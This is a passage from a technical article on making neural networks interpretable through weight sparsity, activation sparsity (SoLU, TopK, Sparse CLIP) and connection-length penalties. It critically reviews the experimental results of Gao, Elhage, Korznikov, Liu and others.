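In another task, the model has to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. The circuit counts open brackets indirectly. The embedding of an open bracket (the numbers that represent this token in the residual stream) marks its position. A head in layer 2 attends almost equally to every token, so it outputs the average of these marks, which the model uses to measure nesting depth.

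A head in layer 4 then uses the depth as its query. The head includes a fixed term that absorbs the attention when no token scores highly. If the depth is low, this term gets most of the attention and the head has almost no effect. If the depth is high enough, the head's output favours two closing brackets.

This mechanism has a flaw because the average depends on the number of tokens. Suppose the second head responds when open brackets make up more than 15% of the tokens. A flat list with one open bracket in ten tokens has an average of 0.1, so the model correctly uses one closing bracket. A nested list with two open brackets in ten tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model correctly uses two. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens with the same two open brackets, the average falls to 0.05, which should make the model wrongly use one. An unmatched open bracket in a comment before a flat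 list should cause the opposite error. With two open brackets in 12 tokens, the average is about 0.17, which should make the model wrongly use two.

Gao and colleagues found both errors. A code comment with extra open brackets led the model to close a flat list with two brackets. When nested lists became long, the full model, not just the extracted circuit, stopped predicting the second bracket, and these failures tracked the strength of the depth signal. Similarly capable dense models also failed on long lists. These findings are better evidence than a plausible story about what each node does, because the model could have handled long lists correctly.

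The result for dense models suggests, but does not prove, that they use the same averaging mechanism, because they may fail on long lists for some other reason. Gao and colleagues have some broader evidence that sparse and dense models behave alike. Tokens that are hard for a sparse model to predict tend to be hard for a dense one, and the correlation is similar to the one between two dense models trained from different random seeds.

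The simple diagram of the bracket circuit is also incomplete. It has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but the researchers removed parts they considered redundant and rescaled other nodes to compensate. The omitted parts include 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 MLP units in layer 7, which have 1,217 edges to the rest of the network. Rescaling can hide superposition, so the researchers tested it. Removing layer 3's contribution to the depth signal raised the training loss by 0.004 per token, while replacing it with a scaled copy of layer 2's contribution raised the loss by only 0.0007. Layer 3 therefore seems mostly to amplify the same signal, although roughly a sixth of its effect remains unexplained. OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025* contains the model's weights, so other researchers can examine it.

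The third circuit tracks whether a variable called `current` is a set or a string, which determines whether the code should continue with `.add` or `+=`. One attention head copies the name `current` to the token that created the variable, such as `set()`. When the name appears again, another head uses it to find that token and retrieves the type from it. This account is less certain than the other two. Gao and colleagues describe it as what they believe the model does, and they call the computation only partly interpretable.

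### Where units still have several meanings

Even with so few connections, many nodes remain polysemantic. Some nodes in the quotation circuit keep the same meaning across all the training data, but others do not. In circuits for harder tasks, the model often spreads a concept over several nodes that also serve other purposes, although much less than in dense models. The researchers found random nodes from the sparse models "somewhat interpretable", but caution that models this small probably don't represent very complex concepts.

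They suggest two explanations for the overlap. A small amount may be useful to any network, in which case weight sparsity alone won't remove it. Alternatively, the models may be too narrow, since their layers have thousands of units while sparse autoencoders often have millions of features. A wider sparse model could give more concepts their own units, which fits the finding that width improves both loss and circuit size. Nobody has yet trained one wide enough to tell these explanations apart.

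Some nodes have one meaning but are still not simple. One node in the bracket circuit takes one of three levels, depending on whether the position is outside a list, inside a flat list or inside a nested list. Some attention keys grow steadily through the text, which lets a head favour recent tokens. A person can understand nodes like these, but only by explaining how strongly they activate as well as whether they do.

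Sparser weights concentrated the residual stream's activations into a few large values and many small ones, even though no rule applied to the stream directly. Keeping only some of the activations as well improved the trade-off between loss and circuit size, but keeping too few made it worse. Weight sparsity also let the models have more active units before the units became polysemantic. Weight and activation sparsity seem to work best together, when neither is extreme.

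### Describing weights one at a time

The circuits cover only what a model does on chosen tasks, and a unit may do something quite different elsewhere. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a study listed at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, therefore tests whether a short rule can describe when an individual weight matters on general text.

For each weight, they set it to zero and found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most. A language model saw these tokens and wrote up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions. The researchers scored every rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applied, then only where it did not:

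$$r = 1-\frac{C_{\text{rule}}-C_{\text{full}}}{C_{\text{off}}-C_{\text{full}}},\qquad v = 1-\frac{C_{\text{rest}}-C_{\text{full}}}{C_{\text{off}}-C_{\text{full}}},\qquad s=\min(r,\,1-v)$$

Here $C_{\text{full}}$ is the loss of the intact model and $C_{\text{off}}$ is the loss with the weight at zero. $C_{\text{rule}}$ is the loss with the weight restored only where the rule applies, and $C_{\text{rest}}$ is the loss with it restored everywhere else. A good rule has a high $r$ and a low $v$, which means the weight matters where the rule applies and hardly anywhere else.

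Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2.0000, and setting a weight to zero raises this to 2.0004. Restoring the weight only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.00004, so $r$ is 0.9. Restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.00036, so $v$ is 0.1 and the score is 0.9. A rule that picks half of all tokens at random would recover about half the effect in each case and score 0.5. The researchers required $r$ to be at least 0.75 and $v$ to be at most 0.25, and rejected any rule that applied to more than half of all tokens.

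For one weight in Gao and colleagues' model, the rule that the current word is `import` or `from` passed easily. Restoring the weight on those words recovered its entire effect, and restoring it elsewhere recovered nothing. A unit that responds to numbers has nine nonzero incoming weights, and their rules describe different roles, such as detecting single-digit, two-digit or three-digit numbers. A description of the unit as a whole would miss these differences.

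A rule can also pass by luck on the particular text used to test it. A fuller version of the study, from July 2026, therefore rescored every weight on ten separate samples of new text. It counted a weight as robustly interpretable only if its score passed the threshold and was also confidently above the score of an uninterpretable weight. The study covered two sparse and two dense models, including one of each that Drori had trained on simple stories.

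| Model | Training text | Weights | Nonzero weights with a robust rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Python code | sparse | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | simple stories | sparse | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | simple stories | dense | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | general text | dense | 0.4% |

The closest comparison is between Drori's two models, which share an architecture and a training text. The sparse model's rate is about six times the dense model's. The gap between Gao and colleagues' model and Pythia-70m, a small public language model, is much larger (15.0% versus 0.4%), but those two models differ in training text and architecture as well as sparsity.

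The study's conference listing gives higher figures, 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, because it reports the shares that passed a single, less strict check on new text. Repeating the check removed most of the apparent successes in the dense models. For Pythia-70m, only 47% of the variation in scores between weights was consistent across samples, compared with around 85–90% for the sparse models.

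The abstract of the July version gives 12 to 31% for sparse models. Both ends of this range are four or five percentage points below the listing's, so it probably comes from a similar single check on a different run. It cannot be the robust rate, which does not exceed 15.0%. The robust rates are safer for comparing models.

These percentages depend on which language model writes the rules. Switching that model changed them by up to about 30 percentage points, with stronger models finding more rules, but the four networks stayed in the same order. The comparison between sparse and dense networks is therefore more reliable than any single percentage. The rules also describe when a weight matters, but not what it does then.

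By the robust test, about 85% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model and 90% of those in Drori's sparse model still lack a short explanation. Some may need a richer kind of rule. One weight in the quotation circuit keeps the model from closing a string too early, and its importance depends on whether a string is open. Rules based only on the current token scored no better than −0.98, but a rule that could use up to eight previous tokens scored 0.83. The rules in the study could not express ideas like "this phrase refers to a person" or keep track of a string that had opened much earlier.

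Other weights have effects too small to describe reliably. A unit in Drori's sparse model that responds to speech verbs such as "said" and "whispered" has 86 nonzero incoming weights. The researchers analysed the 20 with the strongest effects. Six activate the unit on speech verbs, and three suppress it on verbs such as "thought" and "believed". The effects of the other 66 were too small to distinguish from noise.

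## Training a network in which few neurons are active at once

Limiting the number of nonzero weights restricts which units can influence each other, but any number of units may still be active together. Activation sparsity limits how many are active at once. As the triangle example showed, a feature spread over several units uses more of the allowed activity than a feature with its own unit, so training discourages spreading features across units.

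### Softmax linear units

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic tried a mild version of this on large language models. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the function that each MLP unit applies to its sum. The usual choice, GeLU, is a smooth relative of the ReLU and treats every unit separately. The replacement, SoLU, makes the units compete:

$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{softmax}(x)$$

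Here $x$ is the list of sums for the whole layer. The softmax turns these sums into shares that add up to 1, as in an attention head, and each unit's sum is then multiplied by its share. This resembles lateral inhibition in the brain, where an active cell suppresses its neighbours.

For example, suppose a layer has eight units. One feature puts 4 on a single unit, and another puts 2 on each of four units. The two patterns are equally strong when measured by the sum of squares, which is 16 for both. SoLU turns the 4 into about 3.5 but each 2 into about 0.44, because the four units split the shares. The spread-out feature is now much weaker, so training favors giving features their own units.

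With SoLU alone, a model predicted only about as well as an ordinary model 30–50% smaller, and the drop in performance was greater in larger models. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by following SoLU with layer normalisation, which subtracts the average from the activations and divides them by their standard deviation. With this step, models of up to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights) matched the performance of ordinary models within about 5% of their size.

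The researchers then judged the units themselves, without knowing which model each unit came from. They spent one or two minutes per unit looking at text that activated it strongly, and called it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, training the network to have few neurons active at once raised the share of interpretable units from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model, the share rose only from 33% to 42%. With 60 units judged per model, that is about 25 units compared with 20, and chance could easily produce such a gap. Elhage and colleagues don't know why the benefit shrank. One possible reason they give is that units in larger models represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognise.

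Some of the gain also came from the extra normalisation. A 16-layer model with the normalisation but without SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the model with both.

The normalisation has a worse problem, which is that it brings hidden features back. In the example, it turns the 3.5 into about 2.6 and each 0.44 into 1. SoLU had shrunk the spread-out feature's activations to an eighth of the other feature's, and now they are more than a third. In fact, the division that creates the competition has no effect on what the model computes, because the normalisation cancels it:

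$$\text{LN}(\text{SoLU}(x)) = \text{LN}(x \cdot e^{x})$$

The researchers inspected the activations before the normalisation, where a spread-out feature hardly shows, but the rest of the model uses the activations after it. To check whether this mattered, one of them sorted about a thousand examples for a unit that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". Weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to these words after the normalisation than before it. The test was informal and he knew which examples were which, but he found the effect striking. Someone who looked only at the activations before the normalisation could therefore believe they understood the whole layer when they had missed many of its features.

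Elhage and colleagues still considered SoLU an improvement because they could understand more units than before. They later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about their test. The examples that activate a unit most strongly show what it does when it is very active. A unit that training has pushed to appear to have a single meaning at high activity may still have other meanings at lower activity.

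### Why a single active unit can have several meanings

Anthropic's researchers also tried much stronger sparsity, up to models in which only one unit could be active at a time. This removes superposition, because the model can't represent features with overlapping combinations of active units. But Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) report in *Towards Monosemanticity* that the units were still polysemantic, and they use a small example to explain why.

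Suppose there are four features, A, B, C and D. They are equally common, never occur together, and each one determines the next token. The model has one unit, which is either on or off. If the unit is on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. If the unit is on for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens. The average losses are

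$$\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \ln 2 \approx 0.69$$

The unit with two unrelated meanings gives the lower loss, so ordinary training prefers it.

In this example, the unit lowers the loss by exactly the amount of information in its on/off state, which is greatest when the unit is on half the time. A unit for one rare feature is nearly always off, so it lowers the loss only a little, and a unit that pools many rare features lowers it more. A unit for a single feature does better if that feature is common enough. If A made up 70% of inputs and the others 10% each, a unit for A alone would give a loss of about 0.33, compared with 0.44 for a unit shared by A and B.

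The result also depends on the loss function. If training minimised the squared error of the predicted probabilities, both versions of the unit would score 0.5, so training would not favour either. Language models are trained with the logarithmic loss, so Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture cannot make them fully monosemantic. They turned instead to sparse autoencoders, which are trained with squared error on the activations of a finished model.

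I think the argument is right about complete monosemanticity, but it leaves room for large improvements. The pressure to share a unit comes from having more features than units. If the example had four units, each feature could have its own and the loss would be zero. So the argument is a reason to combine sparse activity with a much wider layer, and to expect that some units will still mix rare features.

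### The Sparse Transformer

Korznikov and colleagues combine the two. Their Sparse Transformer has a very wide MLP with a strict cap on the number of active units:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = V_{out}\,\text{TopK}(\text{ReLU}(V_{in}\,x))$$

$V_{in}$ and $V_{out}$ hold the weights into and out of the units. TopK keeps the $K$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. If four units have sums of 1.4, 0.9, 0.5 and −0.3 and $K$ is 2, the first two keep their values and the other two become zero. A ReLU layer would also have kept the 0.5. SoLU only made such values small, and the normalisation could enlarge them again, but rescaling a zero leaves it at zero.

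The researchers trained 35 models on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Each model has 5 layers and a residual stream of 256 numbers. Its MLPs have $M$ times that many units, where $M$ is 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64. The researchers set $K$ to 8, 16, 32 or 64 or left it out, and trained one model for each combination of $M$ and $K$. Very sparse layers tend to collect dead units, which never activate, so every 1,000 steps the researchers restarted units that had almost stopped activating. For closer study, they chose the model with $M=32$ and $K=8$, where only about 0.1% of the units in a layer can be active at once.

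The scores of this model and of the loss-matched and width-matched dense models appeared earlier. The table adds the smallest dense model and shows how far each score lies above chance:

| Model | Units per layer | Active at once | Score | Above chance (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest dense | 256 | no cap | 0.565 | 0.065 |
| Loss-matched dense | 1,024 | no cap | 0.605 | 0.105 |
| Width-matched dense | 8,192 | no cap | 0.667 | 0.167 |
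| Sparse Transformer | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 | 0.366 |

Korznikov and colleagues describe the sparse model's gain over the loss-matched model as 43%, which comes from dividing 0.866 by 0.605. Guessing scores 0.5, so it makes more sense to compare how far each score is above chance. By that measure, the sparse model's score is about 3.5 times the loss-matched model's and 2.2 times the width-matched model's. These ratios are imprecise because the dense models' scores are so close to chance. Given the 95% interval of each score, the first ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 8. The difference of 0.26 between the sparse and loss-matched scores is safer to quote.

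They also looked at 20 random units by hand, at high, medium and low levels of activation, and found a specific concept for every one. One unit responds to planning verbs such as "discuss" and "brainstorm", and another to the lesson at the end of a story. This check is better than the one for SoLU because it includes weak activations, where the descriptions fit less well. For example, one unit responds to the colon or dash before a surprising object ("they saw something beautiful: a rainbow"), but it also activates, at about a tenth of its peak, on the word "it" in "Lily didn't like it".

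To see how mixed units arise, the researchers trained a dense layer of 1,024 units to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each sparse unit was represented mostly by about 20 dense units, and each dense unit drew mostly on about 150 sparse ones. One dense unit combined body parts, verbs after "they", and expressions of time. This mixing matches what superposition predicts, and it occurred with features that a network learned from text rather than features that researchers made up. The experiment shows what compression does to units, but because the dense layer was trained only to copy a sparse one, it doesn't prove that ordinary dense models are compressed versions of sparse ones.

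### Circuits of about a dozen units

Sparse activity also makes it easier to trace a single prediction. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the Sparse Transformer predicts "eat" with a probability of 0.98. Korznikov and colleagues ranked the MLP units by their effect on this probability and added them one group at a time, keeping all other units at zero. With 11 units, the probability reached about 95% of its original value. When they switched off only those 11 units, it fell to about a fifth, whereas switching off 11 random units left it almost unchanged.

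Early units in the circuit respond to words such as "for" and "something", other units respond to a named character who is hungry, and later units raise the probability of "eat". To test the hunger unit, the researchers set it to −5 times its normal value. The probabilities of "eat", "eating" and "ate" dropped sharply, and those of unrelated verbs such as "spin" and "wonder" rose.

They repeated the search for 15 more prompts. Of the 16 in total, 15 reached 95% within 50 units, needing between 3 and 49 units with a median of 12. Some of these circuits are incomplete. For a prompt that ends in "mirror", three units were enough to reproduce the prediction, but switching them off left the predicted word with about 90% of its probability. The model evidently has other ways to reach the same word, so the three units are only one of several sufficient explanations.

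This median can't be compared directly with the circuit sizes in weight-sparse models, because those circuits handle a whole task, while each of these explains one prediction on one prompt. The counts also leave out attention, which has no sparsity limit in this model. The cap also leaves few activations to search. If the prompt about Jack is ten tokens long, at most 400 MLP activations in the entire model are nonzero (8 units in each of 5 layers for each token). Korznikov and colleagues don't report the same count for a dense model, so it's unclear how much smaller these circuits are than a dense model's.

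### How much width pays for sparsity

Capping activity raises the loss, and adding units lowers it. Korznikov and colleagues fitted a formula to the final validation loss of all 35 models:

$$L(M,K) = 1.696\; M^{-0.038}\, K^{-0.015}$$

Reducing $K$ from 64 to 8 divides it by 8, which raises the predicted loss by a factor of $8^{0.015}$, or about 3%. To cancel this, $M$ has to grow by a factor $m$ for which $m^{0.038} = 8^{0.015}$, so

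$$m = 8^{0.015/0.038} \approx 2.3$$

Cutting activity eightfold therefore requires slightly more than doubling the width. Combining the extremes of the 95% intervals for the fitted exponents gives a width increase by a factor of between about 1.9 and 3.

This modest tradeoff applies to making a sparse model sparser. The tradeoff is larger when replacing a dense model with a sparse one, because the main model needs eight times as many units per layer as the dense model it matches.

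The formula is also less accurate for the main model than its overall fit ($R^2 = 0.944$) suggests. It predicts a loss of about 1.44, but the actual loss is 1.466. This error of about 0.025 is more than half of the roughly 0.044 difference in loss that the formula predicts between $K=64$ and $K=8$ at that width.

There are several reasons to doubt that the same exponents would hold for a large language model:

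- Children's stories need few concepts. Korznikov and colleagues say that their units capture surface patterns, the states of characters and simple story conventions, and that abstract reasoning and world knowledge are out of reach at this size. Eight units per layer may be enough to describe a word in a story about a lost toy and far too few for a word in a legal contract.
- Only the width of the MLP and the cap varied. The depth, the residual stream and the random seed stayed the same throughout.
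- Very sparse models waste part of the added width. The loss kept falling up to the largest width, $M=64$, but with $K=8$ the share of dead units there was 22.9%, compared with 3.5% at $M=32$.

The fit also describes only the loss. Korznikov and colleagues report an interpretability score for just one of their 28 sparse models, so their work doesn't show whether a cap of 64 would have given nearly the same readability with a lower loss. SoLU's weak result at 64 layers is another reason for caution, although SoLU is a much softer constraint. I'd want to see interpretability scores for a wide, capped model trained on general text before relying on the exponents.

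### Sparse activity in a model of images and text

*Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test, in image recognition. It modifies CLIP, a method that trains one network on images and another on captions, so that an image and its caption get similar lists of numbers and mismatched pairs get different ones. Qin, Venhoff and colleagues applied a ReLU to the final list, so that no number can be negative, and made the list 72 times as long, with 55,296 numbers instead of 768.

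This method has no explicit cap or penalty on activity. CLIP compares two lists by multiplying them number by number and adding up the products. If negative numbers are allowed, (1, 1) and (1, −1) give a total of zero even though both positions are active in both lists. Without negative numbers, the total is zero only if the lists have no active position in common. Training pushes mismatched pairs towards low totals and therefore towards different positions, and most positions end up at zero for any given image.

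In small experiments, the ReLU worked better than an L1 penalty or a TopK rule. Those two cut the number of active positions sharply from the start of training, while the ReLU let sparsity develop gradually. Gao and colleagues similarly had to remove weights gradually.

The full-size model trained on 2.2 billion pairs of images and text, and about 0.66% of its positions are active on a given input. The paper's claim is that interpretability does not have to cost accuracy, and its results are mixed:

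| Test | Dense CLIP | Sparse CLIP (0.66% active) | Sparser version (0.47% active) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, average of six general datasets | 75.1 | 75.6 | 75.1 |
| Classification, average of six specialised datasets | 80.4 | 81.0 | 79.9 |
| ImageNet alone | 78.0 | 77.1 | 77.0 |
| Finding the image for a caption | 45.5 | 43.7 | 41.8 |
| Finding the caption for an image | 62.7 | 59.9 | 57.0 |

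The gain in the first row comes from a single dataset, ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs on which the sparse model scored 4.1 points higher. On the other five general datasets it scored about 0.2 points lower on average. Classification accuracy changed little overall, but retrieval scores fell by two or three points, with a larger drop in the sparser version. Qin and colleagues suspect that sparse lists concentrate on the main subject of an image, whereas the captions in the retrieval test usually mention several things. They also note that the longer list adds 14% to the parameters of the image network, so they can't tell whether the gains come from sparsity or from size.

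The evidence on interpretability is weaker. Qin and colleagues used the original CLIP network to measure how similar the images that activate each position are to one another. The sparser version scored 0.559 on ImageNet, compared with about 0.52 for two sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained on ordinary CLIP models, and 0.485 for the dataset as a whole. The evaluation uses one CLIP network to score another, with no human test, and does not include the dense model's own units for comparison. The constraint also applies only to the final list. The layers that compute it remain dense, so a person might be able to read the network's output without being able to follow how the network produced it.

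The active positions seem to influence later processing. When the researchers attached a language model to the sparser version, changing one or two positions was enough to make it describe a dog as a cat. Large changes to many positions often made its answers break down.

### The Dragon Hatchling

Some designs borrow much more from the brain. Of these, *The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues, 2025), from the company Pathway, makes the largest claims. It replaces the transformer with a network of locally interacting units whose activations are sparse and never negative. As the model reads, it strengthens the connections between units that are active one after the other, a rule neuroscientists call Hebbian learning. These temporary connection strengths serve as its working memory.

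Kosowski and colleagues report that the model matches GPT-2-like transformers of the same size, from 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They also report that individual connections are monosemantic even in models with fewer than 100 million parameters, meaning that a particular connection strengthens whenever the text is about a particular concept. If that held up, it would be important because researchers could read the model's memory of a text as well as its units.

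Outside checks have so far covered only the first of these claims, and not very well. SlayerLab's *BDH vs Linear-Attention Baselines* trained versions with 25, 50 and 100 million parameters on translated parliamentary speeches and found a validation loss about 0.5 to 0.6 lower than that of the best competing architecture. But the runs lasted only 4,000 steps, and the largest version did worse than the smallest, so they don't show how the design scales. CodeSOTA's *Dragon Hatchling, trained in Polish* (2026) describes a model with 25.3 million parameters, which its author trained mainly to confirm that Pathway's code works from start to finish. The note labels this run a SlayerLab experiment, so the two checks probably come from the same source. Neither tested whether the connections are monosemantic, so that claim still rests on Pathway's own evidence.

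## Charging a network for the length of its connections

The units in the weight-sparse and activation-sparse models have no positions in space, so a diagram of even a very sparse layer can be a tangle of crossing lines. When training penalizes long connections, units that work together tend to end up close together, and a person may be able to spot the groups on a plot of the weights.

### Evolved networks with a connection cost

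Neuroscientists had long suggested that brains might be modular because connections use resources. In 1992, Jacobs and Jordan found that simulated neural networks became more modular when they also had to keep their connections short, but a later study did not reproduce this with other learning algorithms. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) then tested the idea in evolving networks. Each network had eight inputs, which acted as an eight-pixel retina, three small hidden layers and one output. It had to determine whether the left and right halves of the retina both contained a target pattern.

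Clune and colleagues used simulated evolution instead of training these networks in the usual way. They started with a population of 1,000 networks and, over 25,000 generations, copied the networks with random mutations, making more copies of the fitter ones. In one set of 50 runs, fitness depended only on the share of correct answers. In another set, networks with a smaller sum of squared connection lengths also had an advantage.

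The researchers measured modularity with a statistic called Q, the share of connections inside modules minus the share expected from random wiring. With two equal modules, random wiring would put half the connections inside modules, so a Q of 0.4 means about 90% are inside. The median Q was 0.42 with the connection cost and 0.18 without it. In 56% of the runs with the cost, the modules also matched the task, with the left and right inputs in separate modules. This never happened without the cost.

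The cost did not harm performance on this small problem. The median network with the cost answered every pattern correctly, compared with 98% for the median network without it. When the researchers changed the question to whether either half contained a pattern, the networks with the cost adapted in a median of 3 generations, compared with 65 for those without it. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues later found that a connection cost also leads evolved networks to arrange their modules in a hierarchy (*The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, 2015).

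Clune and colleagues got qualitatively the same results when they penalized the number of connections instead of their length, so in these networks having few connections was enough to produce modules. That is a reason to compare any distance penalty with plain sparsity. They also say that modularity makes evolved networks easier to understand, but they did not test this.

### Positions, a penalty and swaps

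Liu and colleagues add a connection cost to ordinary training. In brain-inspired modular training, they place the units of each layer at even intervals along a horizontal line and stack the lines one above another. The loss becomes

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\Big(\sum_{i,j} d_{ij}\,|w_{ij}| + y_*\sum_j |b_j|\Big),\qquad d_{ij} = |x_i - x_j| + y_*$$

Here $\ell_{\text{pred}}$ is the prediction loss, $w_{ij}$ is the weight from unit $i$ to unit $j$ in the next layer, and $b_j$ is a bias. The units' horizontal positions are $x_i$ and $x_j$, $y_*$ is the gap between layers, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. If all units had the same horizontal position, every connection would have the same length and the penalty would be an ordinary L1 penalty on the weights. In the experiments with formulas, the researchers raised $\lambda$ tenfold for the middle half of training and then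 lowered it again.

Every 200 training steps, the method also tries swapping units within each layer. It ranks the layer's units by the total size of their incoming and outgoing weights and takes the top few (6 in the smaller experiments, 30 in the larger ones). For each of these, it finds the swap with another unit in the layer that would give the lowest wiring cost, and makes the swap if that is lower than the current cost. Swapped units keep all their weights.

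For example, suppose a network has two layers of two units each. The units in a layer are 1 apart and the layers are 0.1 apart. The lower left unit connects to the upper right one, and the lower right unit connects to the upper left one, both with a weight of 1. Each connection is 1.1 long, so the wiring cost is 2.2. If the two upper units trade places, both connections run straight up and the wiring cost falls to 0.2. Each upper unit still receives the same signal through the same weight, so the network computes the same function. The plain L1 penalty stays at 2.

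Ordinary training would have trouble reaching this arrangement because it changes the weights in small steps. It would have to shrink the two crossed weights while growing two straight ones. Halfway through, each upper unit would receive a mixture of both signals, so the predictions would probably get worse before the wiring got shorter.

Since a swap never changes the function a network computes, researchers could sort the units of any trained network in the same way. Swapping alone only tidies the diagram. When combined with the distance penalty during training, it can also affect what the network learns, because a unit's new position determines which of its connections are penalized most from then on.

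### Separating locality from sparsity

Liu and colleagues tested the parts of their method on a small problem, computing $x_1x_4 + x_2x_3$ and $x_1x_4 - x_2x_3$ from four input numbers. They trained networks with no penalty, with L1 alone, with L1 plus either the distance penalty or swaps, and with all three. L1 alone gave a fairly sparse network without visible modules. The full method gave the simplest diagram, with two parallel modules, which fits a task built from two products. The full method's test loss was slightly higher than with no penalty but lower than with L1 alone.

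Liu and colleagues then removed the smallest weights and biases from each network and tracked how the loss rose. The full method and L1 plus the distance penalty both beat L1 alone, so here the distance penalty produced a sparser network than L1 alone. The swaps mainly made the diagram clearer, which they judged by eye.

### What the diagrams reveal

The method works best on tasks whose structure the researchers already know. One network had to compute two formulas that share no inputs, and it split into two separate modules. Another had to compute the distance between two points, $\sqrt{(x_1-x_2)^2+(x_3-x_4)^2}$. Its third hidden layer had a single active unit, whose activation closely followed the sum under the square root.

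These networks are small enough to write down as formulas. In the first one, Liu and colleagues found that the network approximates a square as

$$x^2 \approx -1.33x + 1.84\,\sigma(1.53x)$$

where $\sigma(x) = x/(1+e^{-x})$ is the function that each unit applies. This gives 0.98 at $x=1$ but only 0.83 at $x=-1$, where the right answer is also 1. A person can therefore see both the method the network uses and where it is inaccurate. In another experiment, a network that separates two crescent-shaped clouds of points kept only six useful hidden units. Setting any one of its remaining visible weights to zero caused some points to be misclassified.

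The best-known example is modular addition. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 58 and has to give the remainder after dividing their sum by 59, so 40 and 30 give 11. After training, the diagram looked like a tree with three roots, each a module. Two of the modules placed the numbers around a circle, and the third placed them in a bow-tie shape. Other researchers had found circles in networks trained on this task, but only after further analysis. Here the circles lined up with individual units, probably because the penalty also applied to the numbers that represent each token.

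Liu and colleagues then switched off one module at a time. Accuracy fell from 100% to 15%, 29% or 34%, depending on the module. It seems more likely that each module supplies part of the answer than that the modules work much like majority voters, as Liu and colleagues describe them. If the three modules were each usually right on their own, losing one would reduce accuracy much less. Neighbouring positions on a circle of 59 are only about 6 degrees apart, so a module that uses one circle would score the right answer and its neighbours almost equally. A second circle with the numbers in a different order could tell them apart. The drops in accuracy fit this explanation but do not prove it.

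The permutation task shows how a tidy diagram can mislead. The network had to combine two rearrangements of four objects, and only nine of the units that represent the rearrangements stayed active. Liu and colleagues point out that this matches the nine numbers in the 3 × 3 matrices that can represent the 24 rearrangements. One unit did record whether a rearrangement was even or odd. But the best linear conversion they found from the matrices to the network's nine numbers left 56% of the sum of squares unexplained. The network used some other nine-number code, so the matching count was weaker evidence than it seemed.

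Diagrams become less informative as tasks become less mathematical. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Liu and colleagues arranged each layer as a flat sheet and stacked the sheets in three dimensions. The trained network had 38 strong detectors in its first layer, and swapping had put the outputs for 1 and 7 next to each other. Most weights in the middle layer were negative, which suggests that the network recognises digits partly by the absence of certain patterns. The researchers could not explain why this happened, and they did not trace how the network recognises any particular digit.

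The final structure also depends on the starting weights. In modular addition, randomly changing these weights by about one part in a million was enough to alter the connections from the second hidden layer to the output, although the modules mostly stayed in the same places. Different random seeds gave different trees, usually with an odd number of modules. A description of one trained network may therefore not apply to another, even if both are readable.

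### How modest the loss is

Liu and colleagues say that their method achieves interpretability with "no or modest" loss of performance. Their own results support this for some tasks better than for others:

| Task | Measure | Without the method | With it | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent formulas | loss | 0.0058 | 0.0074 | 1.3 times |
| Formulas with shared squares | loss | 0.000011 | 0.000085 | 7.7 times |
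| Distance between two points | loss | 0.00012 | 0.0013 | 10.8 times |
| Line fitting from one example (transformer) | loss | 0.000072 | 0.00018 | 2.5 times |
| Handwritten digits | accuracy | 98.5% | 98.0% | 1.3 times |
| Crescents, modular addition, permutations | accuracy | 100% | 100% | none |

An elevenfold increase in loss is large, but the errors remain small in absolute terms. For the distance between two points, the typical error (the square root of the loss) rises from about 0.011 to 0.036, on a quantity that can be as large as 2.8. That hardly matters to a scientist who wants to find the form of an equation. It matters more for judging how the method would do on harder problems, because both networks solve the tasks that showed no drop in performance perfectly, so a small loss of capability could not have shown up on them. Liu and colleagues also did not test a dense model with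 the same loss as the sparse one, and such a model might have been simpler too.

### An independent test with automated circuit discovery

*Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024) tests whether the method helps an automated search for circuits, which does not depend on looking at diagrams. Nainani trained five networks on handwritten digits, using the same five combinations of ingredients. He then looked for the circuit that detects closed loops, which distinguish an 8 from a 3 and a 6 from a 5.

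The search uses activation patching. The network processes an 8 and then a 3, and the researcher copies one unit's activation from the first run into the second. If this moves the output towards the output for the 8, the unit probably helps to detect the loop. Nainani kept the most important units in each layer and measured how far this circuit's output was from the full network's. He repeated the process for straight lines, with pairs such as 4 and 9.

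| Training | Output gap, loops | Output gap, lines | Connections left in the loop circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, distance penalty and swaps | 1.27 ± 0.18 | 1.33 ± 0.30 | 1.4% |
| L1 and distance penalty | 1.80 ± 0.29 | 1.47 ± 0.32 | 1.8% |
| L1 and swaps | 1.95 ± 0.28 | 1.69 ± 0.38 | 3.7% |
| L1 alone | 2.34 ± 0.49 | 1.38 ± 0.27 | 4.5% |
| No penalty | 8.94 ± 1.98 | 7.12 ± 1.59 | 13.7% |

Most of the improvement over the ordinary network comes from L1. The full method clearly beats L1 alone on loops, but the 0.05 difference on lines is far smaller than the margin of error. The margins of error come from resampling the test images, so they do not include variation between training runs.

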